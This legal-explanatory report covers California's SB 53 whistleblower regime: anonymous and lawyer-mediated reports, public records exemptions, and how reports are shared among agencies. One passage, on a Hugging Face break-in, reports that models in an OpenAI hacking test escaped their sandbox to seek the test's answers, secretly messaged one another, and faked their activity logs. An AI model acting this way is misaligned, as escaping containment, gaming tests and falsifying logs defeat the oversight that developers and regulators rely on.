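Giving a name mainly lets the office ask the reporter follow-up questions. Most first reports leave something out, often because the author doesn't know which details matter legally. An engineer may describe a failed safeguard but forget to mention whether the model was in use inside the company at the time. An investigator who has her name can find out with a short call, but otherwise he has to guess or ask the company.

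A name also helps show that the reporter is a covered employee, because the office can check her job against the definition. Her status matters for the records exemption as well as for her protection. An anonymous reporter can describe her role, but the office can't easily confirm the description, and a precise one narrows down who could have written it.

Signing a report makes it more credible, because the author accepts a risk by giving her name and the office can ask how she knows what she claims. A document such as a test log can add some credibility to an anonymous report, because investigators can compare it with the company's own records. An unsigned claim about what a manager said in a meeting is much harder to use, because its value depends on who heard it.

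If a case reaches court, the state will need admissible evidence. An anonymous letter is usually hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it describes, and courts generally exclude hearsay. A case that began with an anonymous letter can still succeed, because the letter can lead investigators to company records and witnesses that supply the proof.

A reporter who has given her name may have to be one of those witnesses. The Attorney General can subpoena people as well as documents, and testimony in court is normally public. Before she signs, an insider should ask herself whether she would be willing to testify. Staying anonymous does not fully protect her from having to testify, because investigators may interview everyone who worked on a test, including her, without knowing that she wrote to them. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who give information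 to a public body's investigation if they have reasonable cause to believe that it discloses a violation.

The last advantage of giving a name is a stronger retaliation claim. SB 53 protects a covered employee from retaliation "for disclosing" information and does not require her to sign her report. To win, she must show that the report contributed to her punishment. If she wrote anonymously, she must prove that the report was hers and that the company knew or suspected this. A signed letter in the state's files proves the first point but not the second, since the state may have kept her name from the company.

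An anonymous reporter can prepare for this by leaving a dated copy of the report with a lawyer. She can also identify herself later. If her manager starts asking who wrote to the state, she can send a second letter saying she wrote the first. The state would then know who she is before the company takes any action against her.

The company might also punish the wrong person, for example by firing a colleague who had nothing to do with the report. SB 53 protects employees who disclose information, so a colleague who disclosed nothing may have no claim under it. Section 1102.5 is broader and also forbids retaliation against someone the employer believes has reported. It would help the colleague if the report concerned a violation of law, but probably not if it concerned only a danger.

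### How often anonymous reports hold up

There is no good measure of how often anonymous tips about AI companies turn out to be true. Neither California office has published figures on the reports it has received under SB 53. The first annual summaries are due starting in 2027, and the law does not require them to separate anonymous reports from named ones.

Companies' internal hotlines provide the nearest comparison. Yearly figures from NAVEX, a firm that sells hotline software, show that its customers have generally confirmed a smaller share of anonymous reports than of signed ones. People with weak evidence may be less willing to sign, and an investigator who cannot ask questions will close some true reports as unproven, so the gap does not mean that anonymous reporters are less honest. Hotline reports also tend to concern matters such as harassment or misuse of expenses, where the outcome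 often depends on one person's word against another's. Records should make it easier to establish whether a company ran a particular safety test.

Public reporting portals attract many irrelevant submissions. In October 2025, New York's Attorney General opened one for reports about federal immigration officers. Straight Arrow's *NY AG Letitia James gets hundreds of taunts, racial slurs* found that most submissions from a one-month period were irrelevant, and many consisted of racial abuse sent from fake email addresses. Little can be inferred from this about insiders at AI companies, who have a specific subject and usually some evidence. But staff who read submissions like these will be quick to discard anything unsigned and vague, so an anonymous reporter should include a fact the office can check in the first two sentences.

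### Reporting through a lawyer

An insider can hide her name and still answer questions if a lawyer reports for her. The best-known model is the whistleblower program of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. It pays people whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, and anonymous tipsters must use a lawyer to qualify for payment.

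The lawyer checks the client's identity and sends the SEC a report without her name. The client signs her own copy under penalty of perjury, and the lawyer keeps it. She must agree in advance that the lawyer can hand over that copy if the SEC suspects her of lying. Otherwise, the SEC learns who she is only when it is time to pay her. So although the SEC does not know her name, her lawyer has confirmed that she is a real person, and she has something to lose by inventing a story.

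SB 53 has no such system, but it doesn't prevent a lawyer from writing to the Attorney General for an unnamed client. The lawyer could confirm that the client works for a large developer and that her job meets the definition of a covered employee. He could also pass on the office's questions and discuss terms before she decides whether to come forward.

One of three legal uncertainties is whether a lawyer's letter counts as the employee "disclosing" information to the Attorney General. It probably does, because courts must interpret SB 53 liberally and the lawyer is speaking for her, but no court has decided the question.

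Another question is how well the arrangement protects her name if someone demands it in court. Lawyer-client privilege covers what she tells the lawyer in confidence. It does not always cover the fact that she is a client, but courts have sometimes protected a client's identity when naming her would reveal what she consulted the lawyer about. She should ask the lawyer about this before signing anything.

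An insider who consults a lawyer also has to work out what she may show him. SB 53 lists the people to whom a covered employee may disclose information, and her own lawyer is not on the list. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 partly fills this gap by giving people immunity from trade secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not clearly cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law. An insider with that kind of concern should first describe it to the lawyer in general terms and let him decide which documents he needs.

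Cost is an obstacle to getting legal advice. Lawyers in SEC whistleblower cases often work for a share of the award, but SB 53 offers no award. A court can award legal fees after a successful retaliation case, but that does not help someone who wants advice before anything has gone wrong. Nonprofits that support whistleblowers, such as The Signals Network, may be able to help an insider find a lawyer she can afford.

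### Portals that let an office write back

Some authorities do part of the lawyer's job with software that lets them question a reporter without knowing her name. She submits a message through a website, receives a code or a private inbox, and returns later to check for questions.

New York's Attorney General launched an online whistleblower portal in 2019. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2019) explained that users had to download Tor, software that hides where an internet connection comes from. Each complaint received a unique code, which the reporter used in later messages. Cadwalader's *NY AG Launches Online Whistleblower Portal* said the portal was meant to let people communicate with the office without compromising their identities.

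Gurrieri (2026) reported in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* that James issued her alert to AI workers on September 17, 2026. It is unclear whether the alert directs workers to the same system as the 2019 portal. Mondaq describes the 2026 portal as secure and confidential, which is a weaker promise than anonymity. Before relying on it, an insider should check whether the form lets her both leave her name blank and read replies.

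New York has a clear advantage in who will handle the reports. On November 17, 2026, its Attorney General's office announced an AI enforcement unit. The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) described it as apparently the first state team in the country to work only on AI. The unit was still hiring lawyers at the end of November. Its main new tool, a frontier AI law called the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Until then, a tip about a skipped safety test would need to fit some other law, such as New York's data security rules.

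The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, has had a reporting tool since November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and receive questions and updates through an encrypted inbox. The tool accepts reports about breaches of the AI Act, so it may not cover a danger that doesn't break the Act's rules.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report anonymously and suffer retaliation after someone identifies them, a situation SB 53 does not address. The directive was due to cover reports under the AI Act from August 2026. However, an employee in San Francisco probably cannot enforce it against a California employer, so the tool gives her a good way to communicate but very little protection.

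California's Attorney General has no comparable system. An insider can instead open an email account that she uses for nothing else and put the address in an unsigned letter. This is less secure than a well-designed portal, because an email provider may hold information that leads back to her.

| How she reports | Can the office ask questions? | Can it confirm her job? | How hard is a retaliation claim? |
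|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned letter, no contact details | No | No | Hardest: she must prove that she wrote it and that the company suspected her |
| Unsigned letter with a new email address | Yes | Not easily | Slightly easier: the messages help to show that she wrote it |
| Lawyer for an unnamed client | Yes | The lawyer can vouch for it | Easier: the lawyer has a dated record |
| Signed letter | Yes | Yes | Easiest, though she must still show that the company knew or suspected |

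For most covered employees with serious evidence, reporting through a lawyer is the best choice, because it gives the office nearly everything a signed report would. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer should include a way for the office to reach her. An insider whose colleagues already know that she objected gains less from anonymity, since the company will suspect her first, and she may be better off signing to secure her legal position.

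### Following an unsigned tip through the office

In the earlier example, a safety evaluator's managers skipped a promised cyberattack test before hundreds of her colleagues began using a new model. She might mail the Attorney General an unsigned letter instead of using the hotline.

The letter arrives at the Public Inquiry Unit among the consumer complaints. If it begins "My company does not care about safety and people will die", it will look like many others and probably go no further. A better letter begins by naming the company and stating that it broke SB 53 by failing to follow its own published framework. It then gives the framework page that contains the promise, the name of the model and the date staff started using it. A Unit employee who has never heard of SB 53 can still see that this belongs with the department's lawyers.

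A lawyer there can check several things without contacting anybody. The duty to follow a framework applies only to large developers, and the company's revenue should show whether it is one. The framework is on the company's website, so the lawyer can read what the company promised. A true report can still fail if the framework commits the company to testing "where appropriate", because managers may then have broken no promise. The lawyer might then close the file, or consider whether the skipped test is evidence of a danger. SB 53 lets employees report such a danger but doesn't allow the lawyer to penalize it.

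If the promise is firm, the lawyer can next look for confirmation in the summaries of internal-use risks that the company regularly sends to OES. If the summary for that period does not mention a cyberattack test, the letter becomes more believable. If it describes one in detail, either the letter is wrong or the company has misled the state, which would be a separate violation. SB 53 does not expressly require OES to share these summaries with the Attorney General, but he enforces the duty to send them, so he has a good reason to see them.

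The office can then issue a subpoena, which would almost certainly be valid under the *Brovelli* test. The Attorney General enforces SB 53, so he has authority to ask. A demand for the test plan, the results and the approval to release the model to staff is specific and directly relevant to whether the company kept its promise. He can add written questions about who decided to skip the test and why. If the company published the framework with parts blacked out, he can demand the full version, which SB 53 requires it to keep for five years.

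The company may comply, ask for a narrower demand or refuse. If it refuses, the office must go to court. In the concrete block case, a judge's order to produce the company's documents came three weeks after the subpoena, but the dispute over that order lasted until the following August.

If the company has no test results and a manager's email approves the release without them, the state has a strong case and no longer needs the letter. The state would not have to show that anyone was hurt. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar excuse for a company that fails to follow its framework.

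The company might instead produce the results of a test that a contractor ran in the spring under a different name. The evaluator knows that the contractor tested an earlier version of the model, which had no access to the tools that make the new one dangerous. The investigator doesn't know this, and the documents don't make it obvious. If the evaluator gave an email address, he could ask her whether this was the promised test and learn within a day that it wasn't. Otherwise, he may reasonably conclude that the letter was mistaken and close the file. She wouldn't find out, because no one has to tell her.

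## Checking whether a report can be obtained under the Public Records Act

The Attorney General and OES will almost certainly refuse a journalist who asks for an insider's report or a company that asks for reports about itself. SB 53 exempts most insiders' reports from the Public Records Act, and older exemptions cover nearly all the others.

But the offices can choose not to use these exemptions, and an office that shows a report to one outsider may lose the right to withhold it from everyone else.

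### What SB 53 exempts, and why

The exemption is section 22757.13(f) of the Business and Professions Code. The text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers three kinds of document:

- a report of a critical safety incident submitted to OES "pursuant to this section";
- a developer's report to OES on catastrophic risk from using its models internally;
- a "covered employee report" under the whistleblower sections of the Labor Code.

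SB 53 takes these reports out of the Act altogether. Normally an agency must black out the exempt parts of a record and release the rest. An older version of the Act, California Government Code's *§ 6250 et seq*, gives the public "any reasonably segregable portion" of a record, and the current version keeps that rule. The Attorney General does not have to release any part of a covered employee's letter or show that releasing it would cause harm, and the exemption never expires.

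The Legislature had to justify this limit on public access because in 2004 California's voters wrote a right of access to government records into the state constitution. The provision, as the California Supreme Court has quoted it, makes "the writings of public officials and agencies" open to public scrutiny. Any later statute that limits the right must include findings that identify the interest it protects and show why that interest needs protection.

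SB 53 has one sentence of such findings, in Section 6 of the bill as LegiScan reproduces it. The sentence says that information in these reports "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident" if the public saw it. It does not mention the privacy or job of the person who wrote the report.

That omission could matter in court, because the constitution also requires judges to read limits on access narrowly. The text exempts both a description of how a model helped a tester make a nerve agent and a complaint that a company reported an incident four days late, but the Legislature's reason fits only the first well. SB 53 instructs courts to interpret it liberally, but a statute cannot override the constitution. The bill's purposes also support both confidentiality and disclosure, since one of its opening findings describes whistleblower protections as a means to "increase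 transparency".

### Reports that the exemption may miss

Because the billing engineer is not a covered employee, SB 53 does not clearly exempt his letter to the Attorney General about the missed deadline. A court would have to ignore the word "covered" to exempt it, though his lawyer could point out that section 1107.1(j), in the same chapter of the Labor Code, preserves other employees' right to report violations under section 1102.5. A contractor's letter falls outside the exemption because a contractor is not a covered employee either.

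Whether a report is exempt can also depend on which office receives it. If a covered employee writes only to OES about a danger that has not yet caused an incident, her letter is not exempt, because it does not report a critical safety incident and the whistleblower sections do not list OES as a recipient. The same letter to the Attorney General would be exempt.

An agency that withholds a record must show that an exemption applies, which is harder when a letter is unsigned. The Attorney General could use the letter's contents to argue that a covered employee wrote it, for example if it quotes test results that only the safety team had seen. An anonymous reporter does not need to describe her job just to help him withhold the letter, because the older exemptions do not depend on her job.

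Another gap is that SB 53 exempts incident reports submitted to OES but not a company's 24-hour emergency notice to a city police department or county health office. Such a notice needs some other exemption to be withheld, and it could easily mention the employee who discovered the problem.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the reporting threshold

The hardest case is a report to OES about an event that OES does not consider a critical safety incident, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models broke in during a test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that linked their isolated environment to the outside, reached a machine with internet access, and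 went looking for the test's answers at Hugging Face, which recorded more than 17,000 automated actions.

Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for homeland security at OES, testified at an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An OES spokesperson told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

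OES's view is easy to defend for three of the four kinds of incident, because nobody has reported a death, an injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The remaining kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, requires no injury. SB 53 excludes evaluations "designed to elicit" the deception itself, which is a narrower exclusion than KQED described when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running.

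Mission Local, describing an independent investigation, wrote that the agents in OpenAI's test left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Because the test was about hacking, an employee could argue that this was deception outside a test of deception. She would also need to show that it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is open to dispute.

If she made that argument in a report to OES, the report might not be exempt. OES's own view is that no critical safety incident took place, so the document is not literally "a report of a critical safety incident". To refuse a journalist's request, OES would have to rely on an exemption for reports of such incidents after testifying that the event was not one.

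A court would probably avoid this result by exempting any report that presents an event as a critical safety incident, whether or not OES agrees. SB 53 requires OES's reporting system to ask for "the reasons the incident qualifies", which implies that OES decides whether it qualifies after the report arrives. If secrecy depended on that later decision, nobody could know when filing a report whether it would stay private. But the issue is open, and the constitution's rule of narrow reading supports the opposite answer.

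The invitation on OES's website to submit reports "confidentially" does not determine whether the public can obtain them under the Act. In *San Gabriel Tribune v. Superior Court* (1983), a California appeals court held that a city's assurance of confidentiality could not make a public record private.

### What the offices write about a report

An office that receives a report also creates other records, such as an intake log, staff emails, a memo to a director or a running count of reports. SB 53 exempts the report but does not mention these other records. An email passage that quotes the report is probably exempt too, since otherwise anyone could read exempt reports by requesting emails that quote them.

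The rest of the email needs its own exemption. One exemption covers preliminary drafts, notes and internal memos. As worded before the California Legislature renumbered the Act, it applies only if the agency does not keep them "in the ordinary course of business" and the public interest in withholding them clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. An office that routinely files its memos therefore cannot use this exemption to withhold them.

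The number of reports is even harder to withhold, because it reveals nothing that any reporter wrote. An office that has never counted its reports can probably decline to do so for a request, since the Act gives access to existing records and generally does not require agencies to create new ones. However, the annual reports due from 2027 will require some counting.

### The exemption for complaints and investigations

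Most reports that SB 53's exemption doesn't cover fall under a broader one. California Government Code section 7923.600 exempts "records of complaints to, or investigations conducted by" a list of agencies that includes both the Attorney General's office and OES. It applies regardless of the author's job or whether the report is signed, so it covers the engineer's letter, a contractor's letter and most unsigned tips.

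It probably also covers a report to OES about an event below the threshold, as long as the report complains about something. A neutral account is less clearly a complaint, but an insider can remove the doubt by writing "I am making a complaint about [company]" in the first line.

The leading case on how much the section protects is *Haynie v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2001). Elgin Haynie asked the Los Angeles County sheriff for records about deputies who had stopped his car, and the sheriff gave him a summary instead. A trial court denied his request, but the Court of Appeal ordered the county to release records and to list the ones it considered exempt. The California Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that records of an investigation are exempt from the start, even if no enforcement action is expected and nobody has placed them in an investigative file.

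According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2001), the court reasoned that disclosure would let suspects disappear or threaten witnesses and would make citizens reluctant to report crimes. This reasoning supports protecting the person who reports, while the Legislature's stated reason for SB 53's exemption does not.

The exemption for investigative records continues after an investigation ends. The California Supreme Court held this in *Williams v. Superior Court (Freedom Newspapers, Inc.)* (1993), where a newspaper sought a sheriff's investigative records. An appeals court later described the exemption as lasting "indefinitely" in *Rivero v. Superior Court (Smith)* (1997). So if the Attorney General looks into a complaint, finds nothing and closes the matter, the complaint stays exempt.

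In *Asked and Answered*, a legal advice column from the First Amendment Coalition, a Californian open-government group, a lawyer explains that the federal exemption for investigative files, by contrast, ends with the investigation unless the agency has some other ground for withholding them. One such ground protects confidential sources, so an insider who sends the same letter to the Attorney General and to a federal agency should ask the federal agency in writing to be treated as a confidential source.

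The First Amendment Coalition's *Accessing consumer complaint records* (2009) suggested that the exemption for investigations might not cover one in which the Attorney General is assessing civil liability rather than a crime. SB 53 carries only civil penalties, so this argument could apply to almost any investigation under it.

The argument is probably wrong, at least for the insider's own letter, because the section exempts complaints to the Attorney General on any subject. The First Amendment Coalition has also explained that *Haynie* covers investigations into whether "a violation of law" may occur, and that phrase is not limited to crimes. But it does not cover an inquiry into a danger that breaks no law. If the Attorney General opened such an inquiry, a journalist would have a better chance of getting the staff's notes than the letter that prompted it.

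In *Weaver v. Superior Court* (2014), an appeals court held that the exemption did not cover court filings in a prosecutor's files. If the Attorney General attached an insider's letter to a public filing against her employer, journalists could read the letter in the court file.

### Secrecy rules in other laws, and the public-interest balance

California Government Code section 7927.705 allows an agency to withhold any record that another state or federal law exempts from disclosure or prohibits the agency from disclosing. According to the First Amendment Coalition's *CPRA Primer* (2023), several hundred exemptions apply through this section. They include the privileges in the Evidence Code, which matter more in a lawsuit than in a records request.

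They also include the hotline's duty to keep information confidential during the initial review of a call, one of the few cases where state law forbids the Attorney General from releasing an insider's information.

The company's own papers get stronger protection. Section 11183 of the Government Code makes it a crime for an official to reveal confidential business information obtained through an investigative subpoena, except for a few permitted uses such as court testimony. The Public Records Act's index of secrecy laws, in California Government Code section 7930.140, lists section 11183. The California Attorney General's *Return to Order to Show Cause By Way of Answer to Petition* (2023), filed in a dispute over police records, argues that section 11183 requires the office to withhold subpoenaed records.

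If that argument is right, some documents in the file on a skipped safety test would be more confidential than others. The Attorney General could choose to release the evaluator's letter, but releasing the test plan that the evaluator's employer handed over could be a crime.

If no specific exemption applies, an agency can still withhold a record under California Government Code section 7922.000. To do so, it must show that, "on the facts of the particular case", the public interest in withholding the record clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosing it, so it must release the record if the two interests are closely balanced.

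This balance protects names better than the contents of reports. In *Rackauckas v. Superior Court* (2002), the California Court of Appeal cited an earlier ruling that prevented a newspaper from learning who had complained to the city of San José about airport noise. An employee who has put her career at risk has a stronger claim to privacy than those people did. But a judge could order the office to release her letter without her name and job title, and that might not hide her identity if only five people at the company knew about the test she described.

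### When an office can release a report anyway

These exemptions are optional for the agency, except for the outright prohibitions. In the leading case, *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012), a teacher sued to stop his school district from giving a parent records of an investigation into a complaint against him. The Court of Appeal allowed that kind of lawsuit but ruled against him, explaining that the Act's exemptions permit an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. Someone who wants to block a release must therefore find a law that forbids it.

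An insider who learned that the Attorney General planned to publish her letter could therefore not rely on section 22757.13(f) to stop it. She would have to argue that the release violated her right to privacy under the state constitution, or the hotline's duty of confidence if she had called the hotline and its initial review was still going on. If she had reported to OES about internal use of a model, she could also cite SB 53's limit on access to such reports, though that limit may not cover insiders' reports. She might not learn of the release in time to sue, because the Act does not generally require an agency to warn a letter's author before releasing it.

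Neither office has an obvious reason to publish an insider's letter. A more realistic danger is that an investigator shows it to the company to get a reaction.

Under California Government Code section 7921.505, an agency that discloses an exempt record to "a member of the public" waives the exemption and cannot then refuse the record to others. The California Legislature's *AB 473* (2021) lists the exemptions this rule covers in section 7920.505, including the one for complaints and investigations. The rule also covers "other similar provisions of law", which probably include SB 53's exemption, since it too exempts records from disclosure.

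The Act treats a company as a member of the public. Some of the waiver rule's ten exceptions let a regulator show records to the business it supervises, and the Legislature presumably wrote them because doing so would otherwise be a waiver. They cover banks and other financial institutions, companies under the former Department of Business Oversight, and health plans under the Department of Managed Health Care. None names the Attorney General or OES.

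So if a lawyer in the Attorney General's office gave the evaluator's employer her letter in an informal meeting, a journalist could argue that the state had to release it to everyone. The state therefore has its own reason not to give the company the letter. Investigators can instead ask the company questions based on the letter without handing it over.

An agency can hand over a record in a lawsuit, or share it with another agency that agrees to keep it confidential, without losing the right to withhold it from the public. A reporter who shows someone a copy of her own letter doesn't waive the exemption either, because only a disclosure by the agency can do that.

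An accidental release would probably also leave a report's legal confidentiality intact. In *Ardon v. City of Los Angeles* (2016), the city had accidentally included documents protected by lawyer-client privilege in its response to a records request. The California Supreme Court held that the release did not waive the privilege. The same reasoning should apply beyond privileged documents to a clerk who sends an insider's report to the wrong person, although the recipient would still know the insider's name.

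### One request for five records

Suppose that in December 2026 a journalist asks both offices for every report about AI developers' safety that they have received since January 1, and for staff emails about those reports. Each office normally has ten days to decide whether it holds records that it must release, and it can extend that deadline by up to 14 days. In this example, the offices hold five relevant records.

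| Record | Likely answer | Main ground | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed letter from the safety evaluator to the Attorney General about a skipped test | Refused in full | SB 53's exemption for covered employee reports | Very high |
| Letter from the billing engineer to the Attorney General about a missed deadline | Refused in full | Complaint to the Attorney General | High |
| Unsigned letter to the Attorney General about a danger that breaks no law | Refused in full | Complaint to the Attorney General | Fairly high |
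| Report to OES from an OpenAI employee about the Hugging Face break-in | Refused in full | Incident report, or complaint to OES | Moderate |
| OES email on why the break-in fell below the threshold, ending with the number of reports received | Released with parts blacked out | No exemption clearly covers the whole email | Low |

Only the evaluator's letter clearly falls under SB 53. A journalist could obtain it only if the Attorney General chose to release it or had already shown it to an outsider.

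The unsigned letter ranks slightly below the engineer's because a warning about a lawful danger is less clearly a "complaint". If a judge decided the letter wasn't a complaint, the Attorney General would need to rely on the public-interest balance and might have to release a redacted version.

For the report about Hugging Face, OES would probably cite both exemptions. A judge who accepted either could leave the threshold question undecided.

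A judge could rule either way on the email. OES could argue that it was part of an investigation, since an event above the threshold would have meant OpenAI had broken its duty to report. But the Attorney General enforces that duty, and OES may only have been deciding how to respond. Snow has already announced the conclusion publicly, so explaining it would do little harm, and the public has a strong interest in how OES reads the law. A judge would probably let OES black out anything taken from the employee's report and order it to release the reasoning and the number.

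The journalist can sue if she disagrees. The judge can read the records privately, and the agency pays the journalist's legal fees if she wins. But because of *Haynie*, she probably won't have a list of what the offices are withholding when she decides whether to sue.

The same request from a company would be more worrying. An AI developer could ask the Attorney General for all covered employee reports about itself since March 1. If the office refuses, it must cite the exemption, and saying that it is withholding reports would confirm that at least one exists. The Attorney General could instead reply that any such report would be exempt, without revealing whether he has one. The Act does not expressly provide for that reply, but it is the safest one for the reporter. The office would need to give it every time, even when it has no such reports.

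### The case for secrecy and the objection to it

The argument for keeping insiders' reports secret is that fewer people would write them otherwise. A covered employee belongs to a small group, and her employer can request records as easily as a newspaper can. Even a heavily redacted letter might show which test she worked on. If the whole letter is exempt, the office also does not have to predict which detail would expose her.

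The other argument, which the Legislature adopted, is security. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted a joint letter from three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. The groups warned that information about developers' internal risks could reach cybercriminals and foreign adversaries unless OES had "ironclad safeguards". Legislators had already removed internal risk assessments from the documents that companies must publish.

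The same letter quoted the expert panel that Newsom had convened, and the passage supports both sides. The panel advised care with the details of specific vulnerabilities but thought companies could publish general information about risks without undermining security.

That distinction is the basis of the open-government objection. A finding that reports "may" contain dangerous information justifies withholding the dangerous parts, and other exemptions already allow agencies to black those out. SB 53 withholds the entire report, including the date of an incident and the company's name. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes in its guide to the Act that the Legislature has declared access to government information "a fundamental and necessary right of every person in this state". The Assembly committee listed no press or open-government organizations among the bill's opponents,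 so legislators may have heard little of this argument.

The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the law works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public cannot find out by requesting the incident reports. KQED noted that reporting an incident to OES does not make it public, and that AI companies have no general duty to disclose such events like the one California imposes on companies that suffer a data breach.

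The objection is strongest for the reports that companies file. A company doesn't face the career risk that an employee does, and OES could remove technical details and publish the rest. The objection is weaker for employees' letters, because removing enough detail to protect the author could leave almost nothing. SB 53 applies the same blanket exemption to both. If the Legislature narrowed the exemption for incident reports, it would have to separate companies' reports from those that employees send through the same portal.

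## Tracing who else can receive a report: legislators, other agencies and courts

Either state office can pass a covered employee's report to legislators, the Governor, federal officials or other state agencies without telling her or removing her name. A judge can also order the office to hand over the report in a lawsuit, where the public records exemption does not apply. To withhold it, the state has to rely on two privileges in the Evidence Code, and the one written for informers does not cover a warning about a danger that involves no violation of law.

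### Passing a report to other parts of government

Under section 22757.13(e) of the Business and Professions Code, which LegiScan reproduces, the Attorney General or OES "may transmit" incident reports and covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The section leaves that choice to the two offices, although CalMatters wrote shortly before the law took effect that legislators and Newsom would see the contents of incident reports.

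The word "appropriate" limits only the state agencies. A federal recipient needs no role in AI safety, so the permission covers even a federal department that buys the developer's models. It probably covers Congress too, so the Attorney General could send an insider's report to a member of Congress, even though, as Luskin noted, it is unclear whether SB 53 protects an insider who writes to that member directly.

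Before passing on a report, an office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security, but not the risk of exposing the reporter's identity or job. Legislators protected the reporter's confidentiality in the Attorney General's published annual summary but not in full reports sent between officials. They may have trusted officials with the reporter's name, though not the public. However, each copy adds people who know the name, and some of them may deal with the company in their work.

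An office complies with the law if it considers the listed risks, even if it then sends the report. Officials are also free to weigh the risk to the reporter. They could treat that risk as a public safety concern, because employees who see the state expose a colleague will be slower to report future dangers.

The Attorney General is most likely to pass on reports that describe a danger but no violation, since the Institute for Law & AI found that he has no clear mandate to act on them himself. Suppose a new model helps a tester through the hard steps of making a nerve agent, and she writes to him about it. She is a covered employee, and the company has broken no promise and published nothing false. The Attorney General has no SB 53 violation to sue over, but he can send her letter to state health officials and the FBI.

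If she had called the hotline, the duty to keep hotline calls confidential during the initial review would still apply despite section 22757.13(e), provided that duty covers reports of danger. The Attorney General could still refer her call to an agency for review, but sending her name to a legislator at that stage would be hard to justify.

Section 22757.13(e) does not mention letters from employees who are not covered. The Attorney General can probably use his ordinary powers to share the billing engineer's letter about a missed deadline, and he would not have to consider the listed risks first.

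### The need-to-know rule for internal use

Under SB 53's stricter rule, section 22757.13(b)(2), OES must let only "personnel with a specific need to know" see its reports related to internal use of models, and must protect those reports from unauthorized access.

The rule binds OES but not the Attorney General, even if both hold the same letter. Whether it applies depends on a report's subject, not its author. The rule does not mention employee reports. If it covers insiders' reports at all, it covers one about a model that deceived staff while they were using it inside the company, but not one about a model the company has already released to the public.

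The rule is hard to reconcile with the permission to forward reports. A legislator is not obviously "personnel", and few legislators would have a specific need to read a particular incident report. The most sensible reading is that OES may forward a report about internal use, but only to named people who need it for their work. That would include a health official who has to judge a chemical threat, but not a whole committee and its staff.

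Section 22757.13(e) does not list the risk summaries that large developers send to OES, so the need-to-know rule governs those summaries, with no competing permission to share them. A company's account of its internal risks is therefore more tightly protected than an employee's letter saying that account is wrong.

### Which disclosure law governs the copy

SB 53's exemption applies to the California Public Records Act and no other law, so its effect depends on where a copy ends up.

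Another state agency that receives the report can also rely on the exemption, because the exemption covers the report whichever office holds it. The agency's auditors may see the report too. Under *Government Code section 13293.1*, confidentiality laws generally do not stop state auditors from obtaining documents, but any limits on releasing those documents then apply to the auditors.

The Governor's office also answers requests under the Act. In a case reported on the California Courts website, the office refused to release an energy adviser's calendars because they would reveal how the Governor and his staff reach decisions. To withhold an insider's report, it could cite SB 53's exemption, and the Act also exempts letters to the Governor. OES is part of the Governor's office, so a copy that OES shares with the Governor's staff stays within that office.

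The Act's definition of a state agency, as printed in the *California Public Records Act* (2004), leaves out the Legislature and the courts. The Legislative Open Records Act governs legislators' records instead, and SB 53 does not mention it. That law exempts members' correspondence and records that other laws make secret, among other things, so the Legislature's lawyers would have good grounds to refuse a journalist's request for a report. Open-government advocates could not easily use the state constitution to challenge a refusal, because the right of access that voters adopted in 2004 left existing protections for the Legislature's records in place.

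A legislator can still choose to disclose a report. SB 53 sets no penalty for a member who reads an employee's letter aloud at a hearing, and a member who believes the public is in danger might feel obliged to do so.

The federal Freedom of Information Act governs any copy of a report held by a federal agency. The agency cannot withhold the copy merely because a state law exempts it. It needs a federal exemption, such as those for personal privacy, confidential business information and law enforcement records. Part of the law enforcement exemption protects confidential sources, which expressly can include state agencies. The California office sharing the report can therefore ask for confidentiality on its own behalf, and a federal agency that agrees has a much better basis for refusing a later records request.

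| Copy goes to | Law on public access | Does SB 53's exemption apply? | What the sending office should ask for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another state agency | Public Records Act | Yes | A written promise of confidentiality |
| The Governor | Public Records Act | Yes | The same, with a short list of readers |
| The Legislature | Legislative Open Records Act | Not directly | Agreement to accept a summary without the name |
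| A federal agency | Freedom of Information Act | No | A written promise to treat California as a confidential source |

The written promise also keeps the sending office from waiving the exemption.

SB 53 does not require the offices to ask recipients to keep a report confidential, although older law does require this for evidence from investigations. *Opinion No. 04-401* (Lockyer and Stone, 2004), a formal opinion of the Attorney General's office, quotes the two provisions. One lets a department give evidence of unlawful activity to prosecutors, including those in other states, or to agencies that enforce the relevant laws. The other lets the Attorney General share what an investigation produced with an agency that helped. Under both, the recipient must agree to maintain confidentiality. An employee's unprompted letter may fall outside both provisions because she sent it before any investigation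 began, but the same agreement would be appropriate for it.

Besides secrecy, a careful office would ask the recipient not to forward the report, not to contact the developer without checking first, and to give notice of any records request or subpoena in time for California to object. Most importantly, it would send the letter without the insider's name and job title unless the recipient could explain why it needed them. The health officials in the nerve agent example need to know what the model did and may want to question the tester, but the Attorney General's staff can arrange that after asking her.

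### Why a court can see what a journalist cannot

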